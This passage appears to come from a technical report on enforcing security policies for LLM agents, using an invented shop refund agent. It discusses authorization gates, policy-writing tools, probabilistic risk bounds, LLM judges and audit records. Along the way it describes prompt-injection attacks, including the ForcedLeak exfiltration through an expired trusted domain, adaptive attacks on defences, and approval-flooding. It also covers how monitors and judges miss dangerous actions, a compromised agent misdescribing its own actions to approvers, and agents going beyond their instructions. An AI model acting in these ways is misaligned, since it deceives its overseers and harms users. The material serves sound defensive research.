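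Anderson assumes that the system has correctly identified each user and that nobody interferes with its communications. The shop must similarly assume that the department head keeps the signing key secret and that the payment service accepts calls only from the gate.

### Three payments

Each time the agent proposes an action, the gate goes through the same cycle:

1. It intercepts the call a(t) before the call reaches the tool.
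2. It reads the current records s(t) and predicts the records that the call would produce, s′ = f(s(t), a(t)).
3. It tests the call and the predicted records against the policy.
4. It runs the call if the test succeeds. Otherwise it blocks the call and tells the model why, so that the agent can try something else.

The prediction matters for rules about totals. If the shop allows $5,000 in refunds a day and has already paid $4,800, a $400 refund looks harmless on its own but would bring the total to $5,200. Predicting the effect of a refund takes one addition. For a command that runs an unfamiliar program, f may be unknown, in which case the gate has to try the command on a copy of the data or block it.

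For the refund agent, the policy for payments could extend `may_pay` like this:

```
def may_run(call, approval, records):
    return (signature_is_valid(approval, HEAD_KEY)
            and approval.order == call.order
            and 0 < call.amount <= min(approval.amount, 500)
            and call.account == records.paying_account(call.order)
            and not records.used(approval)
            and records.paid_today + call.amount <= 5000)
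```

The new conditions require a positive amount, send the money to the account that paid for the order, forbid using an approval twice and cap the daily total. Suppose the department head has signed approvals of up to $400 for order 1042 and up to $300 for order 1050, and the agent proposes three payments:

| Proposed payment | What the gate finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $400 for order 1042 | Every condition holds | The gate pays and marks the approval as used |
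| $400 for order 1042 again, after the customer claims that no money arrived | The approval is already used | The gate blocks the payment |
| $300 for order 1050 | Every condition holds | The gate pays, but the shop loses $150 |

Order 1050 contained two lamps at $150 each, and the department head approved a refund for whatever had arrived broken. Only one lamp was broken, but the customer wrote that both were, so the agent requested a $300 refund. The gate compares this amount with the approval but doesn't check its source. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a gate that requires separate authority for each protected argument of a call. Under such a rule, the amount would have to come from an inspection or another source that the customer doesn't control. If the shop has no such source, no gate can distinguish a true claim from a false one.

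The gate also has to check the approval and mark it as used in one indivisible step. Otherwise two copies of the agent could both find the approval unused and both pay the refund. Marking it before the money leaves is safer than marking it after. If the transfer then fails, the refund is delayed until an employee releases the approval, but it isn't paid twice.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

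A gate sees only the current run, and only up to the present moment. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what this implies for any mechanism that watches a system and stops it before a violation. Let p(σ) be true if a run σ obeys the rule. Such a mechanism can enforce the rule only if it meets three conditions:

- The rule judges each run separately, so a system is acceptable exactly when p(σ) is true for all its runs.
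- A violation is permanent. If p(τ) is false for the run so far, τ, it stays false whatever happens next.
- A violation shows up in finite time. If p(σ) is false, then p is already false for some finite beginning of σ.

Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and every condition in `may_run` is one. A rule that the agent must eventually answer every customer is not a safety property, because the agent could still answer later, so no unfinished run breaks the rule for good. A three-day deadline is broken at a definite moment, but a gate still can't enforce it, because the deadline passes even if the gate stops the agent. Software that can also insert actions can enforce more rules. For example, the shop could run a program that pays any approved refund the agent has left unpaid for two days.

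Noninterference doesn't meet the condition that each run can be judged separately, because it compares runs with different emails. A gate can still enforce a stricter rule that implies noninterference. Schneider's example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The mechanism needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it rejects any message in the second. The same design could enforce the order of work suggested earlier, in which the agent makes all its payments before it opens the mailbox, provided that the agent starts each run without memories of earlier emails. However, the gate would also block later payments that no email influenced.

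Forbidding more runs never breaks a safety property, so the shop can add gates without weakening the existing ones. However, a gate that blocks every action also satisfies every safety property.

### Clicks, web requests and business operations

Schneider warns that the rule about messages works only if the mechanism recognises every way of sending one, including those deep in the system. An engineer therefore has to choose the level at which to write the rules.

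Suppose the refund agent operates the payment service's website by clicking on the screen. A rule about clicks can refer to a position on the screen, but whether a click there pays $400 or closes a window depends on what the screen shows. A rule about web requests is more useful because a request contains an address and named fields, so the gate can read the amount. But several addresses may move money, and the payment service can add another without telling the shop. A business operation such as `pay_refund` takes an order, an amount, an account and an approval as arguments. The shop's rule uses the same terms, so the staff can read the policy and notice a missing condition.

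A rule at this level covers only its own tool, so an agent that also has a browser might reach the payment service without calling `pay_refund`. The shop can prevent this by giving the payment service's credentials only to the gate, so that a click or web request from anywhere else fails.

### Who writes the policy

A person can write the refund agent's policy by hand because every refund follows the same rule. A general assistant needs different permissions for each task, and few users would write them.

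*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a language model write the policy from the user's request. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a tool based on their arguments. For example, a rule might allow messages only to Alice. Ordinary software applies the "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules and blocks any call that matches neither.

The policy often has to change while the agent works. If the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email, nobody knows which tools it needs until it has read the list. Progent handles such changes as follows:

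1. A model decides whether the latest tool call could require an update, without seeing the call's result.
2. If so, a model reads the result and drafts a new policy P′.
3. A solver, a program that finds values meeting a set of logical conditions or proves that none exist, looks for a call that P′ allows and the old policy P blocks.
4. If there is no such call, the new policy takes effect automatically. Otherwise somebody has to approve it.

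If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, every automatic update satisfies

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Planted text can mislead the model that drafts the policy, but it can't give the agent new permissions without an approval. However, this guarantee depends on what somebody has already approved. Suppose the approved policy lets the agent message anyone, and planted text causes the model to restrict this to the attacker's address. The solver accepts the change because the old policy already allowed messages to the attacker.

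On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both agent and policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% while the agent remained about as useful. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion in this test to imitate a careless user, so the solver's check stopped nothing and the low rate came from the policies that the model wrote. The rate was 2.5% when the first policy was left unchanged throughout. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the policies, but that test assumed the reviewer would reject any malicious recipient. Only 6% of updates needed approval, which would keep the reviewer's workload low.

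Shi and colleagues left out two of AgentDojo's attacker goals from their tests of Progent. In both, the attacker only tries to make the agent recommend a different legitimate hotel. They state that Progent can't stop attacks that use only the permissions a task needs. A customer who lies about a broken lamp to get a refund is making this kind of attack, because the agent's task is to pay refunds and it needs permission to do so.

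Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both agent and policy writer. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments and ran the whole test three times. Their adaptive attack tried to persuade the policy writer that the attacker's action was a harmless part of the task. The average attack success rates were:

| Environment | No defence | Progent | Progent, adaptive attack |
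|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The office tasks don't test the defence, because the agent ignored those attacks anyway. Excluding these tasks, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%. Narisetty and colleagues warn that their adaptive attack may have done worse because its milder text also persuaded the agent less. They didn't try an attack that uses only permitted calls. They work for a company that builds products on this kind of defence.

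In this test, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks under attack with Progent, compared with 45.2% without it, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls. Shi and colleagues found little loss of usefulness with GPT-4o, so the small model probably wrote policies that were too strict.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, build and verify the policy before the agent starts work. A model drafts rules from the tool descriptions, harmless tasks and known attacks. To make the rules checkable, ActGov describes every call by a fixed set of records with a limited number of values, such as whether the call sends data out and where an argument came from. A solver then searches for records r and a decision v that are possible under the rules but violate a safety requirement S:

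there exist r and v such that policy(r, v) is true and S(r, v) is false

If the solver finds such a case, the model revises the rules. Once no such case exists and people have reviewed the rules, the policy is frozen. In the main tests, GPT-5.5 revised the rules over ten rounds.

The proof covers every combination of records, but a language model fills in some of them while the agent runs. If the model mistakenly records that an account number came from the user, the verified rules may allow a payment to an attacker. The proof can't rule this out because it assumes the records are accurate.

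Zhang, Peng and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, the benchmark whose tasks require the agent to replan. These are the results with DeepSeek V4 Pro, where the share of completed tasks comes from runs without an attack:

| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
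| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |

Both defences stopped nearly all the attacks and differed mainly in usefulness. Progent did slightly better than ActGov on AgentDojo's predictable tasks and much worse on AgentDyn. ActGov had an advantage because its designers built its rules from half of each benchmark's combinations of task and attack and tested them on the other half, so the same attacker goal could appear in both. When they applied the rules built for AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of its tasks. With the rules built for AgentDyn, it completed 22.4% of its tasks on AgentDojo. A company that adopts ActGov would therefore probably have to rebuild the rules whenever the agent gets new tools or a new kind of work. None of the tests used attacks adapted to the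 defence.

The shop doesn't need a model to write its policy, but an engineer could still use a solver to check whether any combination of records lets `may_run` approve a payment that exceeds $500 or relies on an approval that was already used. The check takes seconds and covers cases that nobody thought to test.

### A trusted domain that had expired

A gate can apply its rule correctly and still let an attack through because an entry in its list is out of date. In September 2025, the security company Noma Security disclosed such a case in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents, and named it ForcedLeak. An outsider could enter text in a company's web form, and Salesforce stored it with the company's sales contacts. When an employee later asked the agent about the contact stored with that text, the text could make the agent collect customer data and send it out in an image's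 web address.

Salesforce allowed such images to load only from a list of trusted domains. One domain on the list had expired, and Noma's researchers bought it for about $5. The check still worked as written, but the data went to a server the researchers controlled. Salesforce has since recovered the domain and restricted the addresses its agents can send output to.

The people who wrote the list meant to trust servers that Salesforce controlled, but the rule named a domain, and a domain's owner can change. A solver would still have approved the domain because it was on the list. ActGov records whether a destination is trusted, and its proof would have relied on the outdated record too. Each entry in such a list therefore needs a person responsible for it and a date when it expires unless that person renews it. The refund agent faces a similar danger if a department head leaves the shop and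 their signing key is still accepted.

### Allowed calls with a forbidden result

Calls that each obey the policy can still cause harm together. Suppose the shop later gives the refund agent a tool for correcting order records, including the account that paid. A fraudster with access to a customer's mailbox asks the agent to correct the account number and then to issue an approved refund. The policy allows the correction, and the refund goes to the account on record, as `may_run` requires, but that account now belongs to the fraudster.

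The shop could forbid refunds to any account that has changed since the purchase. This is a safety property, so a gate can enforce it, but somebody has to think of this combination of calls first. With 20 tools, there are 400 ordered pairs of calls and 8,000 ordered triples. The gate also needs a record of calls from earlier runs, because the fraudster can ask for the correction on Monday and the refund on Friday.

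*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this problem for agents that ask a person to approve actions one at a time. Someone who sees only the latest request can't tell that it completes something the user has forbidden. The proposed system records where data came from and what the agent has already done, and uses this record to show the person what the pending action would bring about. For the refund agent, the request would show that the refund goes to an account that changed on Monday. When the system's monitor was used to allow or block actions automatically, it sharply reduced the number of harmful results.

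### When the call changes after approval

An approved call can also have a different effect by the time it runs. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this stale consent. Suppose an employee approves a refund for "the customer's latest order", meaning a $40 lampshade. Before the agent pays, the customer buys a $450 chandelier. The call hasn't changed, but it now refunds the chandelier. The paper proposes trying out risky calls first, so that people approve the effect rather than the wording.

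*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In five, an approval remained valid after the facts behind it had changed. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the agent did, so delay was not the cause. Santos-Grueiro proposes checking the agent's authority when a change becomes permanent, which would also catch withdrawn approvals.

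Common software for building agents often leaves this gap open. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill audited ten such systems and could test the link between approval and execution in eight mechanisms. Three ran only the call the person had approved, and a fourth did too, unless somebody could write to its stored sessions. In the other four, someone with access to the paused run, its history or a later processing step could change the call after approval. Five mechanisms ran an approved call twice if somebody restored the agent to an earlier state.

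### What people see when they approve

Most agent products leave the final decision on risky actions to a person. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed 15 products that ask for approval while the agent runs, and found that most ask about each command or call. The person usually reads a description that the agent wrote. Weng (2026) points out in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that a compromised agent can describe a harmless action and perform a different one.

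Weng's remedy is to have separate software describe the action. According to *Approval Laundering* (2026), this guarantees that the person sees every security-relevant fact the software can reliably extract. If the software can't classify an action, it marks the action as high-risk or impossible to inspect.

The design by Kodathala and colleagues also ties the approval to the exact call:

1. The gate writes the proposed call in a standard form that includes every argument.
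2. It computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any argument changes.
3. It displays the call on the user's phone, and the phone signs the digest if the user agrees.
4. It runs the stored call once and ignores any later version from the agent.

European rules for online payments already require something similar. The code a payer enters must be valid only for the amount and payee the payer saw.

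In one test, a user asks the agent to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent adds an outsider as a hidden recipient. Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 language models whether to approve the email. All 15 approved it when they read the agent's description and refused it when they read the gate's, which listed both recipients. Across all the attacks in this experiment, the models caught 30% with the agent's description and 98% with the gate's. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material.

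Accurate descriptions don't help if the approver stops reading them. In simulations, an agent that sent a flood of requests still got a harmful one approved 45% to 60% of the time. Kodathala and colleagues were able to check seven mechanisms for a limit on the number of requests and found none. In five of the seven, the model produced 20 requests in a single turn. All their approvers were language models or simulations, so the figures don't show how people would behave.

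There is less evidence about real users. A post on tianpan.co (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests, and that Anthropic sees a risk that they stop paying attention. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are careful. Careful users would approve 93% of requests if the other 7% deserved refusal, but if only one request in a thousand was harmful, users could refuse 7% of requests and still approve every harmful one.

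The shop can measure the department head's attention directly by planting a few false requests among those the head reviews and counting how many the head signs. If the head rejects all 20 planted requests, and the reviews are independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the head's error rate is 13.9%. The planted requests must not lead to real payments, and they should look like the fraud the shop expects.

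The department head signs a record for a specific order and amount before the agent proposes a payment, so the head can look at the order itself and doesn't depend on the agent's account of it. Asking the head to confirm each payment again would add little, because the gate already compares the payment with the signed record. The extra requests would also make it easier to overlook an unusual one. The shop should save such requests for cases that its rules don't settle, such as a refund to an account that has changed since the purchase.

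## Calculating risk when a rule depends on uncertain facts

The gate can check the refund rule because there is a record of every fact the rule depends on. Suppose the shop also lets the agent send case files to the courier that broke a lamp, provided the files contain no personal data about other customers. No record shows whether a file contains such data. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, can estimate this but is sometimes wrong, so the gate has to decide based on a probability.

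*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) keeps the usual cycle of intercepting and checking each call, but its gate calculates an upper bound on the probability that the whole run, including the proposed action, breaks the rule. The gate blocks the action if the bound is above a limit the owner has chosen.

### Why a cut-off for each fact loses information

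A simpler gate would turn each estimate into a yes or no, for instance with a cut-off of 0.5. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to send an outside service some text based on two messages. The policy forbids this if either message refers to a certain company, and a classifier gives the two messages probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of doing so. Both are below the cut-off, so the gate allows the action.

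But one reference is enough to break the rule. If the two facts are independent, the probability of at least one reference is

1 − (1 − 0.45)(1 − 0.25) = 0.5875

If they aren't independent, the probability is highest, at 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70, when the two messages never both refer to the company. It is lowest, at 0.45, when the second message refers to the company only if the first one does. The simple gate has therefore allowed an action that may well have more than a 50% chance of breaking the rule.

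A cut-off of 0.2 would block this action, but also one that depends only on the second message and has a 25% risk. The problem grows with the number of facts. Ten files that each have a 5% chance of containing personal data each look safe on their own, yet the chance that at least one contains some could be as high as 50%.

These calculations require probabilities that match real frequencies, so about 45% of the messages that the classifier scores at 0.45 should refer to the company. For a tool that either works or fails, Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest testing it on labelled examples and using the Clopper–Pearson upper confidence bound on its failure rate. The owner also has to consider the number of runs when setting the risk limit, because small risks add up.

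### The file example

An employee asks an agent to redact the sensitive data in `a.txt`, combine the result with `b.txt`, and send everything to an outside company. A classifier estimates that `a.txt` is sensitive with probability 0.9 and `b.txt` with probability 0.2. The redaction tool fails with probability 0.1.

The method translates each command into a logical rule that says when the new file is sensitive:

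| Command | The new file is sensitive if | Probability if the facts are independent | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redact `a.txt` | `a.txt` was sensitive and the redaction failed | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Combine the result with `b.txt` | The redacted file or `b.txt` is sensitive | 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.300 |
| Copy the combined file | The combined file is sensitive | 0.272 | 0.300 |

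The last column is easier to follow with 100 runs. `a.txt` is sensitive in 90 of them, `b.txt` is sensitive in 20, and the redaction fails in 10. In the worst case, all 10 failures happen when `a.txt` is sensitive, and `b.txt` is sensitive in 20 other runs, so 30 runs leak. In the best case, the redaction fails only when `a.txt` is not sensitive, so only the 20 runs where `b.txt` is sensitive leak. The true probability is therefore between 0.2 and 0.3, and narrowing that range requires knowing how the facts are related.

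If the company blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more, the worst-case calculation blocks this one and the independent calculation allows it.

The difference is larger if the agent redacts `a.txt` twice. If failures are independent, the probability that both attempts fail is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the risk of a leak falls to about 0.207. But a tool that overlooks an unusual name the first time will probably overlook it again. If it always does, the worst-case risk is still 0.300. Using a different tool for the second attempt could help, if tests show that the two tools rarely fail on the same files.

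Assuming independence can also overstate the risk. If an agent combines ten copies of a file that is sensitive with probability 0.2, treating the copies as independent gives a risk of 89%, although the true risk is 20%. The worst-case method gives 100% if it has no information about correlations. Engineers can therefore specify that certain facts are independent, or that they tend to occur together or apart.

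### Finding the worst case quickly

Let x be a list that marks every fact in the run as true or false, and let μ(x) be the probability of that combination. If x_t marks whether the outgoing file is sensitive, the exact worst-case risk is

R* = max over μ of Σ μ(x), summing over all x with x_t = 1

The maximum is taken over every distribution μ that assigns probability zero to combinations that contradict the logical rules and gives each input fact its stated probability or one within its stated range. Standard software can solve this problem, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional fact, exceeding a billion with 30 facts.

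Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use a relaxation, a simpler problem with looser conditions. It keeps only the probability of each fact and the probability that each pair of facts is true together, or 465 numbers for 30 facts. Pairs are enough to express the rules because an engineer can split any rule into steps with at most two inputs. For example, the probability of "u or w" is the probability of u plus that of w, minus the probability of both. The numbers form a matrix that must be positive semidefinite, meaning that the average square of any weighted sum of the facts must be zero or more.

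The relaxation can't understate the risk. Every real distribution produces a matrix that meets the conditions and has the same risk, so the software's search covers every real possibility. It also covers some matrices that no distribution could produce, which can raise the maximum but not lower it. For instance, the published conditions allow `a.txt` to be sensitive with probability 0.9, the redaction to fail with probability 0.1, and both to happen with probability 0.18. This is impossible because two events can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens. An engineer could add that limit as a condition and get a tighter bound that is still safe.

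The gate may therefore block an action that the exact calculation would allow, but the reverse can't happen. In practice the software only approximates the maximum, so the owner should leave a small margin below the limit.

### What the evaluation measured

Solko-Breslin and colleagues used 197 sequences of commands from the benchmark Intercode-NL2Bash and 377 agent runs from another, ATBench. They compared the relaxation with three alternatives. One is Praline, an earlier method for correlated facts by Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs*. That paper gives a medical example in which assuming independence puts the risk of heart disease at 0.07%, while the correct range is 1.5% to 2.1%. The other alternatives are a simulation that assumes independence and a gate with the best single cut-off for each fact. With a risk limit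 of 0.5, the results were:

| Method | Intercode: risky actions blocked | Intercode: blocks that were necessary | ATBench: risky actions blocked | ATBench: blocks that were necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Praline | 100% | 97.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Independence | 70.2% | 100% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Cut-off for each fact | 70.2% | 100% | 95.0% | 100% |

With limits of 0.2 and 0.8, the relaxation again blocked every risky action, and at most 1.7% of its blocks were unnecessary. When the researchers made all the input files in Intercode positively correlated and set the limit to 0.2, 39% of the independent method's blocks were unnecessary, compared with 2% of the relaxation's.

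These tests count an action as risky if its exact worst-case probability is above the limit. The relaxation's perfect blocking rate therefore follows from the proof, and the independent method scores badly partly because it doesn't calculate a worst case. The researchers generated the classifiers' probabilities at random, so the tests don't show how many real leaks the method would prevent. They do show that the relaxation stays close to the exact answer, at least on short runs. The researchers left out Intercode and ATBench tasks with more than 12 input facts and rules because the exact calculation took too long.

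The relaxation took an average of 221 milliseconds on Intercode and 303 on ATBench, compared with 1,015 and 7,227 for Praline. On six larger problems about leaks in cryptographic software, the relaxation took 1,927 milliseconds and Praline took 330. Neither method made errors on these problems. These times are short enough to run a check before each tool call.

Another problem is that the bound tends to rise towards 100% in longer runs. If an agent combines 50 files that each have a 2% risk, the worst-case risk of a leak is 100%. The method also needs a rule for how every command passes on sensitive data. Somebody can write one for copying a file, but an agent that writes and runs its own scripts can create commands that nobody has written a rule for.

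### When an attacker can change the failure rate

The bound allows for every correlation between the facts, but it is only as accurate as the probabilities used to compute it. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that an attacker can't change how often the tools fail, and they leave testing this assumption to others. They justify it by saying that a tool may read only trusted inputs or may be robust to the changes an attacker can make.

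Trusted inputs are a good reason if an attacker really can't change them. If only warehouse staff write to the shop's delivery log, a customer can't make the classifier misread it. But a fraudster can keep rewriting an email until the classifier misreads it. Suppose an outsider can write to `a.txt` and finds text that makes the redaction fail every time. The failure probability for that file is then 1 instead of 0.1, and the worst-case risk rises from 0.3 to 1, but the gate still calculates 0.3.

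An attacker who can't write to any file may still be able to manipulate an agent into trying one sensitive file after another until the classifier fails to flag one. The gate should therefore limit repeated attempts as well as judge each one.

Relying on a tool's robustness has less support. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes a detector for unsafe requests and tests it against an attack. On two models, the attack succeeded for 98% and 94% of 50 harmful requests, and the detector flagged none of them, although the attacker hadn't tried to avoid it. The paper therefore claims only that its detector catches new unsafe inputs from people who don't adapt to it.

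Defences against prompt injection also do worse when attackers adapt. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, recorded the success rate of the most successful attack against each of several defences on a small model. These rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Part of this increase may come from the choice of cases, since the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 selected for vulnerability.

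A failure rate can also change under one kind of attack but change little under others. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained detectors to recognise incorrect tool calls from a model's hidden states during ordinary runs. For one model, the detector's AUROC was 0.695 without an attack and slightly higher under prompt injection and tool poisoning. Under an attack condition called system override, it fell to 0.431, worse than guessing. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its next tokens scored 0.758 in the same condition.

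An engineer can handle this by tracing the inputs of every classifier, as they would for any other decision. If an outsider's text can reach a classifier, the calculation should use a failure probability of 1, unless there is strong evidence for a lower one. The gate can then still use the classifier's output to block an action, but never to allow one.

### Language models as judges

Some products use a second language model to judge whether each action is acceptable. This judge is also a classifier, so the bound must include its failure rate too. In Claude Code's auto mode, a judge replaces most requests for the user's approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive tool results, where most hostile text arrives, or the agent's own explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision.

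Hiding tool results from the judge also hides evidence it may need. If the agent tries to delete a job that the user never named, the judge can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a search or made it up. *ScopeJudge* (2026) describes the same trade-off for agents that test computer security, where a judge that sees more of the transcript has better evidence but also reads more text that an attacker may have written. Hiding tool results doesn't remove all such text, because an agent can copy an outsider's words into the arguments of a tool call.

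Tests of auto mode have produced very different miss rates:

| Test | Dangerous actions that the judge missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 generated attempts to send out private data | 5.7% |
| 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond its instructions | 17% |
| Ambiguous tasks, counting only actions that the judge saw | 70.3% |
| Ambiguous tasks, counting all actions | 81.0% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands in a study of human reviewers | 11% |
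| Attacks by an outside safety company, after improvements | 7% |

The first two rates come from Anthropic's description of the original design, which also reports that the judge blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so its 95% interval is roughly 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but wrongly decided the user had agreed to it.

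The two highest rates come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which deliberately used tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. More than a third of the actions that changed something never reached the judge, because auto mode allows edits to project files without a check. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to the difference in tasks.

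Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the last two rates and warns against applying the 7% to real use. In the same study of reviewers, paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so a judge with a substantial miss rate can still be better than an inattentive person.

Anthropic also reports that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of how well the judge works, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded on average without auto mode, so the judge had almost nothing to stop. The attacks had also been developed against an older model, and the 720 attempts came from only 72 scenarios.

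No single number in the table is the judge's failure rate. If the shop enters 7% into the calculation but its agent's work resembles the ambiguous tasks, the bound will be far too low even though the arithmetic is correct. A rate measured on the shop's own cases would be better, but a fraudster could still look for cases where the judge fails. The rate may also change when the shop edits the judge's instructions or replaces its model, since *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that judges' resistance to attack depends heavily on both.

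### Why more judges may not help

The shop might ask several models and block an action if any of them objects. If three models each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, only 0.1% of dangerous actions get past all three. In the worst case, the models all miss the same actions and the rate stays at 10%, as with repeated redaction.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the errors of real models overlap. Nine models from seven families judged how the two sentences in a pair relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. By the formula used for repeated test runs, the nine models are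 worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar models would be worth more than 2.6. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time.

The task didn't involve attackers or agents, so the exact numbers won't apply to judges of payments. But the overlap probably won't disappear as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. The shop should therefore measure how often its judges miss the same dangerous action, and use that rate instead of multiplying their separate miss rates.

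### Predicting what the agent will do next

Probabilistic model checking calculates the probability that a system described by states and transitions will ever reach a bad state. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, apply it to agents. Their system, first released as Pro2Guard, works as follows:

1. An expert chooses the facts that matter for safety, and each combination of these facts becomes a state.
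2. The system counts how often past runs moved from one state to another. These frequencies form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.
3. During a new run, the system calculates the probability of staying safe from the current state, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

The probability of staying safe from state s is

safe(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) safe(s′), summing over all next states s′

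with a value of 0 for unsafe states and 1 for runs that have ended safely. Suppose that, in past runs without an approval on file, the refund agent paid immediately after reading the email 10% of the time and looked for an approval 90% of the time. After finding none, it still paid in 2% of cases. The probability of an unapproved payment after reading an email is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 11.8%, so a threshold of 90% for staying safe would trigger an intervention.

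Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested this on a simulated household agent running on GPT-4o mini. Without the monitor, 40.6% of runs became unsafe and the agent completed 59.4% of its tasks. When the monitor stopped the agent at a threshold of 90%, 2.6% of runs became unsafe and the agent completed 10.4% of its tasks. When it warned the agent instead, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 47.7% of its tasks. With stored results, each check took less than 50 milliseconds.

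The method has a statistical guarantee, but it didn't apply to the experiments because the researchers learned each chain from only 30 runs. It would have required at least 185 for a simulated car and 530 for the household agent. The guarantee also doesn't cover errors caused by a poor choice of states. If the agent behaves differently after a long conversation but the states don't include the conversation's length, the predictions can be wrong however many runs the chain is learned from.

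Prompt injection is a greater threat to this method than to the bound by Solko-Breslin and colleagues, because it changes the behaviour that the chain is supposed to predict. If a fraudster's email makes the refund agent pay immediately 60% of the time, the true risk is about 61%, but the chain still gives 11.8% because the state "email read" is the same. The worst-case bound is based on what the proposed action would do and doesn't depend on predicting the model's behaviour, so manipulating the model doesn't affect the bound unless the attacker can also deceive the classifiers.

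Other methods make different simplifications. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) checks models whose choice depends only on the current state, which excludes an agent that remembers earlier emails. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) models text generation as a Markov chain and checks outputs up to a limited length. There is still little work on whole agents. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found that ProbGuard was the only study in its collection to address probabilistic safety. The survey mentions one other system, AgentGuard, which updates its model of the agent during use.

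The refund agent's payments need none of these methods, because the gate can look up every fact in the payment rule. If only the shop's staff can write to a file going to the courier, the shop could use the worst-case bound. An employee should check any file that contains a customer's own text.

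## Reconstructing a decision afterwards

The gate let the invented refund agent pay $300 for two lamps because the approval covered that amount and the customer wrote that both had arrived broken. Suppose the courier's damage report arrives a month later and lists only one broken lamp. The shop wants to know what the agent read, why the gate allowed the payment and what to change. It can find out only if it saved the right information when the payment was made.

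### What to record

A list of tool calls isn't enough to reconstruct an agent's decision. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming agent that has to summarise problem reports about a project. Instructions hidden in one report lead it to leak the developer's credentials and delete the project's history. The logs record only the tool calls, which look legitimate without the text that caused them.

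*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a record with eight parts: the call the model proposed, the policy's version and verdict, any human approval, the call that actually ran, its effects, the sources in the context, the software versions, and the authority behind any order from another agent. Recording the proposed and executed calls separately shows whether the call changed before it ran. The record of its effects should come from the system that carried out the call, not from the agent's description.

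To rerun the decision, the shop also needs the full text of the context and the model's exact version and settings. An invented record for the disputed refund might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Context | The shop's instructions and tool descriptions; the customer's email, labelled untrusted, which states that both lamps arrived broken; the order record, with the delivery note labelled as the customer's; the approval record |
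| Model and settings | Exact model version, temperature 1.0, seed 48213, version of the serving software |
| Proposed call | Pay $300 for order 1050 to the account that paid, using approval 77 |
| Policy | Version 5 of `may_run`; all six conditions true; payment allowed |
| Approval | The department head's signature on a refund of up to $300 for whatever arrived broken |
| Executed call | Identical to the proposed call |
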